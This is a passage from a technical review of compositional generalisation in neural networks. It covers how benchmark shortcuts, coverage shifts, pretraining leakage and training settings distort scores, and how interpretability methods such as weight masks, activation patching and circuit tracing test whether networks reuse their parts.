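The two sequences agree whenever the most frequent letter is a vowel. They disagree on "pepper", where filtering first leads to "e", but taking the mode first gives "p", which the filter then deletes. If one sequence is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a network could learn to return the most common vowel whenever these three function names appear. It would then get many of the test strings right without applying the functions one at a time.

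Pruthi and colleagues measure how much of a test is open to this shortcut:

δ = (number of test sequences with an equivalent in training) / (number of test sequences).

They trained small transformers on inputs that list some functions in order, followed by the letters to apply them to. Some networks trained only on final answers, while others also trained on the result of each step. There were six string functions, which can follow one another in 720 orders. To find equivalents, the researchers ran every order on 1,000 strings and linked any two that agreed on at least 1% of them. They then moved linked sequences between the training and test sets to vary δ. The networks trained only on final answers did as follows:

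| δ, % | 0 | 20 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new sequences, % | 0.4 | 6.2 | 10.0 | 22.0 | 44.9 | 78.2 |

Accuracy does not rise in proportion to δ. If every equivalent helped equally, accuracy would be about 39% at a δ of 50%, but the networks got 10%. Training on one equivalent is apparently not enough. In a related experiment, networks needed to train on four or five equivalents of a sequence before they got the test version right.

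In a second set of six functions, almost no two sequences have the same overall effect, because each function is a random lookup table that replaces every letter with a different one. Networks trained on final answers learned the training sequences but scored exactly zero on new ones, at every length from two functions to six. Networks with 12 layers instead of 3 showed the same pattern.

Missing information does not explain the zero. The training set contained 24 of the 30 possible two-function sequences. If "A then B" is missing, a learner can usually work it out from three others: do "A then D", undo "C then D", and do "C then B". The Ds cancel, then the Cs, which leaves "A then B". The red ball could be worked out from three familiar objects by the same kind of cancellation.

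Pruthi and colleagues then added an identity function, which returns its input unchanged. Researchers sometimes use one to pad all sequences to the same length. With this function, "A, B, identity" is equivalent to "A, identity, B". Accuracy on new sequences of familiar length rose from zero to nearly 100%.

The result for string functions depends on which sequences count as equivalent. When the researchers linked only sequences that agreed on at least 95% of strings, a split with a nominal δ of zero still gave 84% accuracy, so weak overlaps are enough to inflate a score. But the 1% rule also has a drawback, because it groups sequences by how they end, for example with union (which merges two strings and drops repeated letters) and then concatenation. Withholding a whole group may therefore also withhold an ending, which could cause some of the drop in accuracy. The lookup tables don't have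 this problem because the researchers split those sequences at random.

If many of the new combinations in a test produce the same mappings as combinations seen in training, an ordinary network that has memorised whole mappings can score as well as a modular network that applies each function in turn. The test then hides the benefit of modularity. If modular training only makes whole mappings harder to memorise, the modular network will score lower, and a researcher may wrongly report that it lost an ability to combine functions, which the ordinary network never had. The test can also make a modular network look better than it is. For example, one module might specialise in "most common vowel" and handle every equivalent sequence, even though no module has learned to filter or sort.

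The networks trained on intermediate steps were more robust, scoring close to 100% on new sequences of familiar length, with or without equivalents. Yao (2026), in *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, likewise argues that training on written-out reasoning encourages composition more than training on correct answers alone. On the lookup tables, these networks were equally accurate on final and intermediate answers. But on the string functions even they took shortcuts, sometimes giving the right final answer after wrong intermediate ones. A test that scores only final answers can therefore overstate how well a network follows the steps.

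### Where a primitive appears, and beside what

Suppose "sort" usually comes first in the training sequences and last in the test sequences. A network that fails this test may be unable to recombine functions, or it may have learned to sort only as a first step. Pruthi and colleagues call this a shift in module coverage. Their modules are functions in the task rather than parts of the network, so "primitive coverage" is a clearer name.

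They measure the shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(*t*) log( P(*t*) / Q(*t*) ).

It is zero when P and Q are identical and grows as outcomes that are common under P become rare under Q. If T_j is the function in position *j* of a sequence of *k* functions, the shift in position is

D_pos = (1/*k*) Σ_j KL( P_test(T_j) ‖ P_train(T_j) ).

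The shift in neighbours compares how often each function T comes directly before each function T′:

D_pair = KL( P_test(T, T′) ‖ P_train(T, T′) ).

For example, in a task with only two functions, "sort" might come first in 10% of the training sequences and 50% of the test sequences. The divergence for the first position is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51. If "sort" never came first in training, the divergence would be infinite. The primitive divergence that Keysers and colleagues used for CFQ would not reflect this shift, because it depends only on how often each primitive occurs, regardless of position.

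Pruthi and colleagues gradually increased the shift in position by making some functions more common at each position in training and the others more common there in the test. Accuracy fell steadily, including for networks trained on intermediate steps. It fell faster on the string functions, where equivalents encourage shortcuts. Shifts in neighbours also lowered accuracy on the string functions, but had little effect on the lookup tables until some test pairs were missing from training altogether.

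The skewed sampling often picked the same sequence more than once. At the strongest setting, a set of 360 sequences contained only 50 distinct ones. Pruthi and colleagues therefore trained comparison networks on equally few distinct sequences, sampled without the skew. Having fewer distinct sequences accounted for nearly all of the drop on the lookup tables but only part of the drop on the string functions.

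Changing the sequence length also changes coverage. Networks trained on intermediate steps did well on sequences close to the training length and much worse on those further from it, and both divergences grew with the difference in length. Networks may therefore fail some length tests because they cannot use a familiar function in an unfamiliar position.

Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, suggest why position matters so much. A standard transformer has separate weights in each layer and learns to carry out one operation after another in successive layers. If "sort" always comes first in training, only the early layers learn to sort. They also tested transformers that use the same weights in every layer, so that an operation learned in one position is available in every position. Sharing weights raised accuracy on PCFG SET's new pairings from 89% to 96%,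 but accuracy on COGS was 77% instead of 81%.

A modular network with a very clean sorting part can have the same problem if that part sits in an early layer. The network would fail when "sort" moved to the end, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that modularity had made it worse at recombining concepts in general. Training on "sort" evenly across positions can instead hide a real difference between networks, because one with a separate copy of "sort" for each position would score as well as one that reuses a single part everywhere.

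### Equivalent programs in a coding benchmark

To see whether equivalence matters outside artificial tasks, Pruthi and colleagues used LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems. One of its tasks is to predict a program's output. It includes several programs that solve the same problem in different ways, so they are equivalent in the relevant sense.

They chose nine problems with six programs each and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, on 100,000 examples. They made three versions of the training set, all the same size, with four of the six programs included for none, five or all nine of the problems. Accuracy rose substantially as more of the problems had equivalent programs in the training set, but it barely improved on problems without them. The pattern held when they replaced the function names with random strings, so the model was not just matching names to answers.

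The case study is weaker evidence than the artificial tasks because programs for the same problem can use different libraries and have quite different structures, and the researchers could not control length, order or coverage. They don't claim that equivalence is the only reason for the gains. Four worked solutions to a problem might also help a model in other ways, for example by making the typical inputs and outputs familiar, and a few problems improved without any equivalent in training. All the main experiments use sequences, so it is unclear how far the findings apply to nested structures like the sentences in COGS.

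### Questions the training data can't answer

Some tests are impossible to pass by the kind of learning that the training data support. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, worked out where this limit lies for networks that learn only by substitution. Pruthi and colleagues vary the functions in the test, whereas Chang and colleagues keep the functions fixed and vary only the inputs. The network receives three tokens and must give the answer

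*t* = f₂( f₁(*x*₁, *x*₂), *x*₃ ),

where f₁ and f₂ are fixed random functions that the network never observes separately.

If the opening pairs (a, b) and (c, d) have the same result under f₁, they give the same answer with any third token. A network that has trained on several cases of this agreement can treat the pairs as interchangeable, so an example that joins (a, b) to a new third token also supplies the answer for (c, d) with that token. The coverage of a training set is every input that a chain of such substitutions can reach from a training example. The first version of the work, *The Coverage Principle* (2025), states the principle that predictions are unreliable outside the coverage if substitution is the only way the network generalises.

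Chang and colleagues tested this with 50 possible tokens. Accuracy on inputs outside the coverage stayed at chance, about 2%, however long training lasted. Accuracy on inputs within the coverage depended on how many third tokens had shown two pairs to be interchangeable. If one such token were enough, 5,000 training examples would have sufficed for all the test inputs made from familiar steps, but accuracy jumped to near 100% only at about 20,000 examples.

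They also proved how the necessary training set grows. If a network needs *k* shared third tokens before it treats two pairs as interchangeable, and there are *n* possible tokens, the number of examples it needs is roughly

N ≈ *n*^(2.5 − 0.5/*k*).

The measured exponent was 2.26, close to the 2.25 that the formula gives for *k* = 2, so doubling the number of tokens requires almost five times as many examples. The exponent hardly changed between models with 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters. If the training set is too small, modular and ordinary networks could therefore both score near chance, whatever their size, hiding a difference that would appear with more data.

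In another task, *x*₂ also feeds directly into f₂, so two opening pairs with the same intermediate result are interchangeable only if they also share *x*₂. Networks trained normally on 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible examples still failed. One reached 96% after 36,000 passes through the data, but it had formed a separate representation of the intermediate result for each value of *x*₂. A network can therefore score high on novel combinations while using many narrow representations where one general representation would be enough. Training on the intermediate result improved accuracy but did not fully remove the problem.

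COGS has a similar problem with natural sentences. Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025), in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, compared an easy COGS task with one that no current model could do. They argue that the hard task's training data leave the correct answer ambiguous or even contradict it. A network that fails may have learned a different rule that fits the training data just as well. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) calls all three structural tasks in COGS unfair but still reasonable as tests, because people easily understand sentences with new structures.

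Both views are reasonable, but they concern different questions. An unfair task can show whether a network shares human assumptions about language, but a test of recombination needs training data that determine the answer. Otherwise, a modular design will look better at recombination than it is if it favours the rule the benchmark's author had in mind, and worse if it favours another rule that fits the data equally well.

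### Words that pretraining had already taught

The combinations that COGS withholds, such as "hedgehog" as an object, may not be new to a pretrained model. In 2022, researchers measured how much this matters for T5 by replacing the withheld words with invented strings such as "bahufowu", after checking that the strings did not occur in T5's pretraining text. In a second version, they used new vocabulary entries whose internal representations started at random. T5's accuracy on all the novel sentences fell from 83% to 64–69% with invented strings and to 32% with new entries.

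The model's accuracy fell partly because the replacement words themselves were harder to handle. The researchers checked for this with control sentences that used those words in familiar positions, such as "bahufowu" as a subject.

| Form of the withheld words | Familiar positions, % | New positions, % |
|---|---|---|
| Real English words | 97.3 | 96.3 |
| Invented strings | 70–78 | 74–80 |
| New vocabulary entries | 79.3 | 36.8 |

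The second column covers only the lexical cases in COGS. With invented strings, T5 did about as well in new positions as in familiar ones. Most of the drop on these strings therefore seems to come from trouble with strange words, so it is weak evidence that T5 had relied on memorised uses of real words. With new entries, T5 scored over 40 points lower in new positions than in familiar ones, which does show a failure to generalise. But pretraining may have caused that failure. In the same test, a smaller T5 scored 28% with full pretraining and 75% with none, perhaps because a pretrained network has trouble fitting random representations into the system it has already learned.

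Earlier evidence suggested that leaked words do not fully explain the benefits of pretraining. *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers* (Orhan, 2021) found that models pretrained only on other languages, or only on computer code, did significantly better on SCAN and COGS than models trained from scratch. Such text would contain few English sentences with test words such as "hedgehog". Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made performance worse, so the pretraining material needs some similarity to the task. Jabbar and colleagues add that pretraining can resolve the ambiguity in the hard COGS task without defeating the purpose of the test.

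The choice of words also affects how models rank. In *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) tested six kinds of model on 18 splits of four datasets and correlated the rankings from each pair of splits. The average correlation was 0.22, compared with 0.76 for repeated runs on the same split, and only 10 of the 153 pairs agreed closely. Agreement improved when they controlled which words the test used. On SCAN's "jump" test, the pretrained models T5 and BART scored 95.0% and 0.4%, so pretraining on text that contains the word "jump" is not enough to do well on the test.

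The same problem appears in recent tests of models that match pictures to captions. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues examined a benchmark that requires a model to prefer a correct caption to one with the attributes swapped. They used COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs, as a stand-in for the training data. Correct captions overlapped with COCO's combinations 79.8% of the time and swapped ones 41.8%, so a model could often choose correctly by preferring the more familiar caption. When Peng and colleagues kept only the items without this imbalance, the ranking of models changed.

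If a modular and an ordinary network are pretrained on the same text, memorised combinations raise both scores and can hide a difference between them. If only the modular network starts from a pretrained model, memorised combinations raise its score alone. Replacing familiar words with invented ones can bias the test against the modular network. In a mixture of experts, for example, the router might send an invented word to unsuitable experts, and the resulting errors would look like a failure to combine concepts.

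### Failures that better training removed

Csordás and colleagues showed that poor training choices partly caused several well-known failures. They used only transformers and changed only basic settings and standard design features.

| Test | Earlier accuracy, % | Accuracy after changes, % |
|---|---|---|
| COGS, novel sentences | 35 | 81 |
| PCFG SET, longer inputs | 50 | 85 |
| PCFG SET, new pairings | 72 | 96 |
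| SCAN, more than 26 actions after training on up to 26 | 0 | 100 |
| CFQ, maximum compound divergence | 19 | 20 |

The largest single improvement on COGS came from training longer. Kim and Linzen had stopped training when performance on familiar sentences stopped improving, a common precaution called early stopping. Networks quickly reach almost 100% on those sentences, but their accuracy on novel ones can keep rising long afterwards. Removing early stopping from Kim and Linzen's program raised accuracy from 35% to 65%. With early stopping in place, changing one random starting point had reduced accuracy to 2.5%.

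Another setting is how large the numbers representing a word are relative to those representing its position, which a transformer adds together. Two choices of this setting gave 62% and 80% on novel COGS sentences, but both gave 100% on familiar ones, so a developer who looked only at familiar sentences would have had no reason to prefer either.

On SCAN, the main improvement came from encoding the distances between words instead of their absolute positions, which made it easier for the network to predict when to end its output. With the original limit of 22 actions in training, accuracy still reached only 20%. That limit removes from the training set entire kinds of combinations that make up 80% of the test.

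Csordás and colleagues also found that loss can mislead even when measured on new combinations. On CFQ, test accuracy rose during training while the average loss got worse. The network got more answers right but became much more confident in its wrong ones. Selecting the version with the lowest loss would have produced a less accurate network.

The better settings barely changed performance on CFQ and improved COGS only on the lexical cases, where accuracy reached 95%. Accuracy on the three structural cases remained at zero. COGS has no separate set of novel sentences for development, so Csordás and colleagues had to look at the novel test sentences while they studied the settings, and some of the improvement may be specific to that test. Zhou, Jiang and Bansal (2023) found in *Data Factors for Better Compositional Generalization* that more complex training sets also improved performance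 on several kinds of novel combination.

A researcher who tunes a new modular method carefully but leaves the ordinary network on its original settings could report an advantage that comes entirely from tuning. On COGS, changing the settings alone made a difference of 46 points. Early stopping could instead make the modular network look worse if modular training slows learning of the general rule. Both networks would stop training at nearly 100% on familiar sentences, and the modular one would score lower on novel sentences only because it stopped too soon.

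## Checking whether a network reuses its parts

Chang and colleagues found with their three-token task that a network can get new combinations right without reusing its parts. They point out that a network can pass most behavioural tests in several ways, so a correct answer isn't enough to tell which one it used.

Researchers can look inside the network for more direct signs of reuse. If a single part handles "red" for cubes, cones and balls, damaging that part should worsen the network's answers about red objects of all three shapes. Changing the part's activity should change the colour in the answer, whatever the shape.

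Any test covers a limited number of combinations, but evidence that one part of a network handles colour for every tested shape is a reason to expect success on other shapes. Reuse also matters to anyone who wants to edit a modular network, because correcting one copy of "red" leaves the other copies unchanged. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) treats compositionality as a matter of behaviour, and treats the study of internals as relevant to a different question, whether a network merely implements a classical symbolic system. That position is reasonable for someone who only wants to know whether the network will name the red ball correctly.

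### Searching for the weights that do one job

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, look for the weights behind a function by learning which ones a network can do without. They train a network normally, freeze its weights, and choose a function, such as adding two numbers. They then train a mask on examples of that function alone. The mask has a 1 for every weight it keeps and a 0 for every weight it deletes. Training minimises

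(loss on the chosen function) + α Σ *l*ᵢ,

where *l*ᵢ is a score that sets the probability of keeping weight *i*, and α is the price of keeping weights. Each weight starts with a 90% chance of staying, and those the function doesn't need tend to disappear. The mask has to be all-or-nothing because one that could rescale weights might build a new function instead of revealing an existing one.

The weights that the mask keeps form a circuit for the function. To test for reuse, Csordás and colleagues invert the mask, which deletes the circuit and keeps all the other weights. Any other function that depends on the deleted weights should then fail too.

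In their simplest test of reuse, Csordás and colleagues trained a network to add two pairs of numbers. It received four numbers and output *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. Each pair had its own input units, and each sum had its own output units. A network that reused its parts would learn addition once and use it for both pairs. They tested a feedforward network, where information passes once from input to output, and an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network.

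| Network | Weights deleted | First sum correct, % | Second sum correct, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Those for the first sum | 20 | 94 |
| Feedforward | Those for the second sum | 92 | 21 |
| LSTM | Those for the first sum | 2 | 100 |
| LSTM | Those for the second sum | 99 | 2 |

Each network lost the ability to compute one sum but could still compute the other, so it had learned addition separately for each pair of numbers. A feedforward network can't use the same weights for two sums at once, but the researchers gave it one pair at a time, with the other blanked out, so it could have reused the same weights.

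Csordás and colleagues found a different pattern in a network that either added or multiplied two numbers, using the same input and output units for both operations. The two operations shared more weights near the input and output and fewer in the middle, where most of the calculation presumably happens. They conclude that sharing depends more on where information enters and leaves the network than on how similar two tasks are.

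They think this happens because ordinary networks are bad at routing. To reuse an adder, a network has to bring both pairs of numbers to it in the same format and then send the results to different places. But the weights that move information also transform it, and the networks had difficulty learning to do one without the other. In another experiment, a network learned a series of digit-recognition tasks that differed only in how the researchers scrambled the pixels. Only the first layer needed to change, yet the network mostly learned new weights until it ran out of free ones. It shared many more weights in its later layers when the researchers biased each new mask towards weights already in use. The network could therefore reuse weights, but ordinary training did little to encourage this.

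Csordás and colleagues also applied masks to SCAN, the benchmark of commands and actions. They trained an LSTM and a transformer on commands of every kind, then trained a mask on only the training part of a split. In the "jump" split, the training part contains "jump" by itself and longer commands with other verbs. If "jump twice" depends on the same weights as "jump" and "walk twice", this mask should keep all the weights needed for "jump twice". But the masked networks did much worse on the withheld commands. In the LSTM's output layer, the mask had removed almost half of the weights for the jumping action. Masks trained on easy math problems, including algebra, also hurt performance on harder problems of the same kind.

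The SCAN result is weaker evidence than the double-addition result. The penalty favors the smallest set of weights that gets the mask's training examples right, and in those examples "jump" never appears with another word. A mask could therefore keep fewer weights by preserving a crude shortcut for "jump" and deleting a general mechanism that the intact network used.

Mask inversion can also overstate reuse. Two jobs might have almost entirely separate circuits but share a few essential weights. Deleting either circuit would then break both jobs. Csordás and colleagues say the method is only suited to finding weights that are completely separate.

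### Separate parts, and why they can pass without reuse

Lepori and colleagues used similar masks and reached a more optimistic conclusion. In one of their tasks, a network sees four pictures, each with two shapes, and has to pick the odd one out. In the other three pictures, one shape is inside the other and touches it. The network could solve this with one detector for "inside" and another for "touching", or with a single template for the combination.

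After training a network on the combined rule, Lepori and colleagues trained a mask on a version of the task where only "inside" matters. They tested the resulting circuit on problems where the odd picture breaks only the "inside" rule and on others where it breaks only the "touching" rule. A separate circuit for "inside" should do well on the "inside" problems and badly on the "touching" ones. They then deleted the circuit from the full network, which should reverse the pattern. If the network has only a template, performance on the two kinds of problems should not differ in either test.

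The differences were generally in the expected direction. Some image networks had separable circuits for both halves of a rule, but others gave mixed results. One set of networks seemed to have a small, separate circuit for "touching" but to use more of the network to compute the number of shapes. The researchers found similar separation in a small language model trained to spot sentences that broke a rule about singular subjects and verbs. Starting that model from pretrained weights made the separation more reliable, though pretraining had no clear benefit for the image networks.

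A successful search for a circuit can be misleading because training a mask is itself a form of learning. There are so many possible masks that one may do the task even in a network that never learned it. Lepori and colleagues therefore repeated the search in untrained networks. The results differed significantly between trained and untrained networks for all but three of their patterns, one of which was the pattern for number.

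These findings conflict less with the earlier ones than they seem to. Lepori and colleagues checked whether different jobs use different weights, and Csordás and colleagues had found some such separation between adding and multiplying. The negative results were about whether the same job uses the same weights in different places, which Lepori and colleagues didn't test. They fairly object that the SCAN experiment didn't test for a circuit for a single operation, such as repeating an action.

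A network could pass the test for separate circuits without reusing any of its parts. For example, the red-ball network with one part each for cubes, balls and cones has separate colour detectors in each part. A colour mask trained on all three shapes would include all three sets of detectors. The resulting circuit could identify colours but not shapes, and deleting it would leave shape recognition intact. To detect reuse, a researcher would have to train the colour mask on cubes and cones alone, then check whether it still worked on balls.

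More direct evidence of sharing comes from transformers. Mondorf et al. (2025) extracted circuits for ten string-editing operations from one transformer. Circuits for similar operations shared many components, and a circuit found for one operation could also work on another. The researchers could also combine circuits to represent more complex operations. The shared components alone might only reflect the common format of the inputs and outputs, but that explains less convincingly why a circuit works on another operation's examples.

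In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) gave small transformers problems that assign numbers to variables and add them. The networks generalised to combinations of variables and numbers absent from training, apparently by using the same component for the addition. The double-addition networks did not show this kind of reuse. The difference may be due to architecture. A transformer applies the same weights at every position in the text, and attention can copy numbers from different places to one position, so it has a built-in way to send them to the same adder.

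### Copying activity from one run to another

Deleting a component can put a network into a state that never occurs in normal use, and that alone may make it fail. Activation patching partly avoids this problem by copying internal activity from one run of the network into another. For example, a researcher runs the network on a red cube and a green cube, then repeats the red run with one component's activity taken from the green run. If the answer changes to "green cube", that component carries information about colour. If the network reuses the component across shapes, the same swap should also change "red cone" to "green cone" and "red ball" to "green ball".

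The result depends heavily on which component is patched. Near the output, the copied activity may contain the whole answer, so patching it will change "red cube" to "green cube" even in a network that memorised both. Patching a component that carries colour can also leave the output unchanged, because another component still supplies the original colour.

In *Circuit Modularity Predicts Compositional Generalization*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use activation patching to give a network a single score, the Compositional Modularity Index (CMI). They describe it in the abstract as a measure of how consistently the network's internal representations respond when one component of the input changes. On SCAN, for instance, a consistent network should respond to replacing "walk" with "jump" in much the same way whether the next word is "twice" or "left".

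They prove that if the CMI on the training data is at least M₀, then

(gap on novel combinations) ≤ (ordinary gap) + O(1 − M₀) + (statistical terms).

The ordinary gap is the difference in performance between the training examples and new examples from the same source. The term O(1 − M₀) means at most some constant times 1 − M₀. The bound's usefulness depends on that constant, which the abstract doesn't give. If M₀ = 0.9, a constant of 1 limits the extra gap to 10 percentage points, but a constant of 10 allows 100, so the bound would guarantee nothing. Any such proof also needs an assumption that connects the training combinations to the novel ones, since a network's behaviour on its training inputs does not by itself limit its behaviour on other inputs.

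Bukkapatnam and Karuturi measured CMI on SCAN and on COGS, the benchmark of sentences and their meanings, in four kinds of transformer: a standard transformer, a Universal Transformer (which applies the same layer repeatedly), one with an added component for relations, and a modular variant. The correlation between CMI and accuracy on novel combinations was 0.94 (*p* < 10⁻⁶).

That *p*-value makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A correlation of 0.94 reaches it only with at least 14 data points, but four architectures on two benchmarks give only eight pairings. Several points must therefore share both an architecture and a benchmark, which makes them likely to resemble each other. If only the four architectures count as independent data points, chance alone would produce a correlation this strong about 6% of the time. An architecture might also have both a higher CMI and higher accuracy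 for some other reason, such as being easier to train. A strong correlation among networks of the same architecture would be more convincing.

CMI measures how consistently a network responds to a change, such as a change of verb, rather than whether the network has modules, as its name suggests. A network could respond consistently even if the relevant activity were spread over all its units. This helps when comparing modular and ordinary networks, because the modular one doesn't get a higher score just for having separate wiring. CMI rose earlier in training in the architectures with a stronger built-in tendency towards modularity. This fits the hopeful prediction about modular training, but gives little indication of how large a benefit to expect.

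### Consistency across inputs

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, measures reuse in existing language models by checking whether the same connections matter across different versions of a task. For each connection *e*, Sun computes

*c*(*e*) = average of (loss with *e* ablated − loss of the intact model).

Here, Sun ablates a connection by replacing the activity it carries with activity from another problem of the same type. The full list of scores is a "soft circuit", which rates each connection's importance by degree instead of counting it as in or out. Sun then ranks the connections by importance for each type of problem and correlates the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. A model has a stable circuit if the rankings agree well on average.

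In the main example, Google's Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters adds two numbers of one to eight digits each. That makes 64 types of problem, and the model has over 79,000 connections to rank. When Sun linked any two types with a correlation of at least 0.6, the types formed about five groups. Problems with the longer number first were in a different group from those with the longer number second. Order doesn't change a sum, so a model with one general method for addition should not treat these problems differently. The model was also more accurate when the longer number came first, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points.

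The number of groups depends on the cut-off. At 0.4, all 64 types form one group, so the model has components that matter for addition in general. As the cut-off approaches 1, each type ends up in its own group. The ranking is also an imprecise measure, because most of the 79,000 connections are probably unimportant for addition, and random changes in their order count as much as changes in the order of the important ones.

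The addition study shows only that unstable circuits and poor accuracy occur together, though Sun calls the link potentially causal. Having a model write out its reasoning made its circuits more stable, but it also let the model do more computation and break the problem into steps, so this doesn't show that stability itself improves accuracy.

An and Du measure consistency in a network's representations, not its connections. Suppose a network has an internal state for "jump" and another for "jump twice". If "twice" has one meaning for every verb, a single operation should turn the state for "jump" into the one for "jump twice" and the state for "walk" into the one for "walk twice". An and Du train a small auxiliary network to find such an operation, written ⋆, and measure how far it misses. They call the result homomorphism error:

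HE = average distance between (state of the whole phrase) and (state of part 1 ⋆ state of part 2).

They trained small transformers on SCAN-like commands with varying numbers of meaningless words, such as "foo", inserted at random. More of these words led to higher homomorphism error, which accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on novel commands. However, the meaningless words could have separately raised the error and lowered accuracy, so the error may not have caused the drop in accuracy.

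An and Du also added homomorphism error to the training loss as a penalty. The error fell and accuracy on novel commands rose (*p* = 0.023). This is better evidence than a correlation because they changed the training and observed the result, but it's unclear why the penalty worked. For "jump twice", the auxiliary network receives the states of both words and has to predict their average. It could do this perfectly by averaging its two inputs, no matter how the transformer combines words. The penalty may therefore favor states that are smaller or less varied, because these are easier to predict within a given margin. Such states could improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to composition.

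Averaging the representations of a phrase's words is also risky in larger models. *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?* (2026) tested eight language models with 124 million to 8 billion parameters. The models combined word meanings gradually over many layers, and their performance fell substantially when the researchers pooled the representations of a phrase's parts, especially in the early and middle layers, so the average of "jump" and "twice" may not correspond to anything a large model uses.

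Another approach is to measure how much a network's features overlap. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) estimates the direction in a network's activity that represents each concept. Concepts with nearly perpendicular directions can be combined and then recovered cleanly, while overlapping ones interfere with each other. The study trained transformers of several sizes on 4% to 80% of the distinct SCAN commands, always with 100,000 training examples in total. Within each network, the amount of interference predicted which combinations would be difficult. Differences between training sets can't explain a pattern inside one network, so this method avoids one weakness of comparing different networks. However, a rare concept might have both a poorly separated direction and a high error rate because the network was trained on few examples of it.

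### Tracing a circuit from start to finish

A more demanding way to check for reuse is to work out every step of the computation. *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2025) does this for a small transformer that learns a rule from its prompt. The transformer has two layers that process the prompt and two that write the answer, with eight attention heads in each layer.

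A simple prompt might state that A = red, B = blue, C = green and D = pink, then give one example of a function: A S D = pink red. The question is B S C. Since S reverses the order, the answer is green blue. The network works this out as follows:

1. Each symbol in the prompt picks up its own position in the question. B gets "first" and C gets "third" (S is second).
2. Each colour picks up the position attached to its symbol, so blue gets "first" and green gets "third".
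3. In the worked example, each colour in the answer picks up the position of its symbol on the left-hand side. Pink gets "third", because D is third in A S D, and red gets "first".
4. To write the first word of its answer, the network attends to the first colour in the worked answer, pink, and copies the label "third".
5. An output head finds the colour with the matching position in the question, which is green, and writes it.

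The network then repeats steps 4 and 5. The next colour in the worked answer is red, which leads to "first" and then to blue.

No component here represents reversal. The same heads would handle a function that repeated its first colour three times, because they depend only on which position each output comes from. In the journal version, *Circuit explained* (2026), Tang and colleagues describe this as a general rule for rearranging tokens that works for a family of functions. This is a strong form of reuse, and a researcher who looked for a separate part for each function would miss it.

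Tang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the output. To see which earlier heads supplied the output head, they froze all but one of them at their average activity and measured how often the output head still attended to the correct colour. They then removed the heads responsible for individual steps. To erase the position information that step 2 passes on, they had to remove two step 1 heads with similar functions together. Someone who removed only one might see little change and wrongly conclude that it did nothing. They also checked their account by editing the network's activity, which changed its answers as they had predicted.

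The network got 98% of 2,000 held-out problems right. Each had a set of colours and functions that never occurred together in training, although some of the individual pieces did. But the same program generated the training and test problems, so the test had no deliberate shift in difficulty. The prompt also demonstrates every function the network needs, whereas a network that names a red ball has no such example and must rely on what it learned about "red" in training. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only a few small models on an artificial task.

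A full account of a circuit can also predict failures, as it did for the list-closing circuit in the weight-sparse model of Gao and colleagues. In simplified form, the circuit's averaged signal is

(number of opening brackets so far) / (number of tokens so far).

A later attention head favours a double closing bracket if the signal exceeds a threshold. Because the signal is an average, it is 0.05 both for a nested list with two opening brackets in 40 tokens and for a flat list with one in 20. This is why the model made errors on long nested lists. The circuit also implies the reverse error, because extra opening brackets earlier in the text raise the signal. When Gao and colleagues put unmatched brackets in a code comment before a flat list, the model wrongly predicted a double closing bracket.

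Gao and colleagues confirmed the long-list failure in the complete model as well as in the extracted circuit. The ordinary models that failed on such lists may also average over the text, but the team did not trace the circuit in them, so a different mechanism could have produced the same error.

The bracket circuit shows that reuse does not guarantee correct generalisation. The model uses the same few components for short and long lists, so it might score highly on a test of circuit stability. But it fails on long lists because the method it reuses only works at the lengths that were common in training.

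Even this account is incomplete. The six main channels in the circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the simplified description leaves out 59 less important components with another 1,217. Interpreting each circuit took a researcher roughly a day, and the tasks were among the simplest Gao and colleagues could find. They also warn that freezing components at their average activity is an imperfect test of whether a circuit explains the model's behaviour.

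### Prediction, cause and description

These methods support different kinds of conclusion, and only some of them test for reuse directly.

| Method | What the researcher does | Result that suggests reuse | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask inversion | Deletes the weights one job needs | The same job also fails elsewhere | Cause, within one network |
| Separate-circuit test | Isolates a circuit, then deletes it | None; it tests only separation | Cause, within one network |
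| Compositional Modularity Index | Copies activity between runs | A change to one component has a consistent effect | Prediction of accuracy |
| Circuit stability | Ablates connections one at a time | The same connections matter in every type of problem | Prediction of accuracy |
| Homomorphism error | Fits one operation to many phrases | The operation fits them all | Prediction; as a penalty, a test of cause |
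| Full circuit explanation | Traces, removes and edits each step | The same steps handle every case | Description of one network, with causal checks |

A measure that predicts accuracy in ordinary networks may not predict it in modular ones. For example, removing most of a network's connections could change how stable its circuits look without changing how it handles new combinations. CMI is the only predictive measure with results from a network designed to be modular.

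Deleting or patching a part can show that it causes a particular answer, but not that reuse causes generalisation. To show that, a researcher would have to increase reuse, keep everything else the same, and see whether accuracy on novel combinations improved. Of these experiments, An and Du's test of a penalty comes closest, but it isn't clear that the penalty increased reuse.

Finding a circuit that looks general is not enough to show that a network reuses its parts either. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied transformers that answer questions by joining two facts. Such networks sometimes "grok": they suddenly start to answer unseen questions correctly, long after they have learned the training examples. Earlier work attributed this to the network forming a "generalisation circuit". The researchers found that networks use the same internal path for familiar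 kinds of question before and after grokking, and that a network can have this path without being highly accurate on unseen ones. Even a mature circuit was of limited use with newly added facts.

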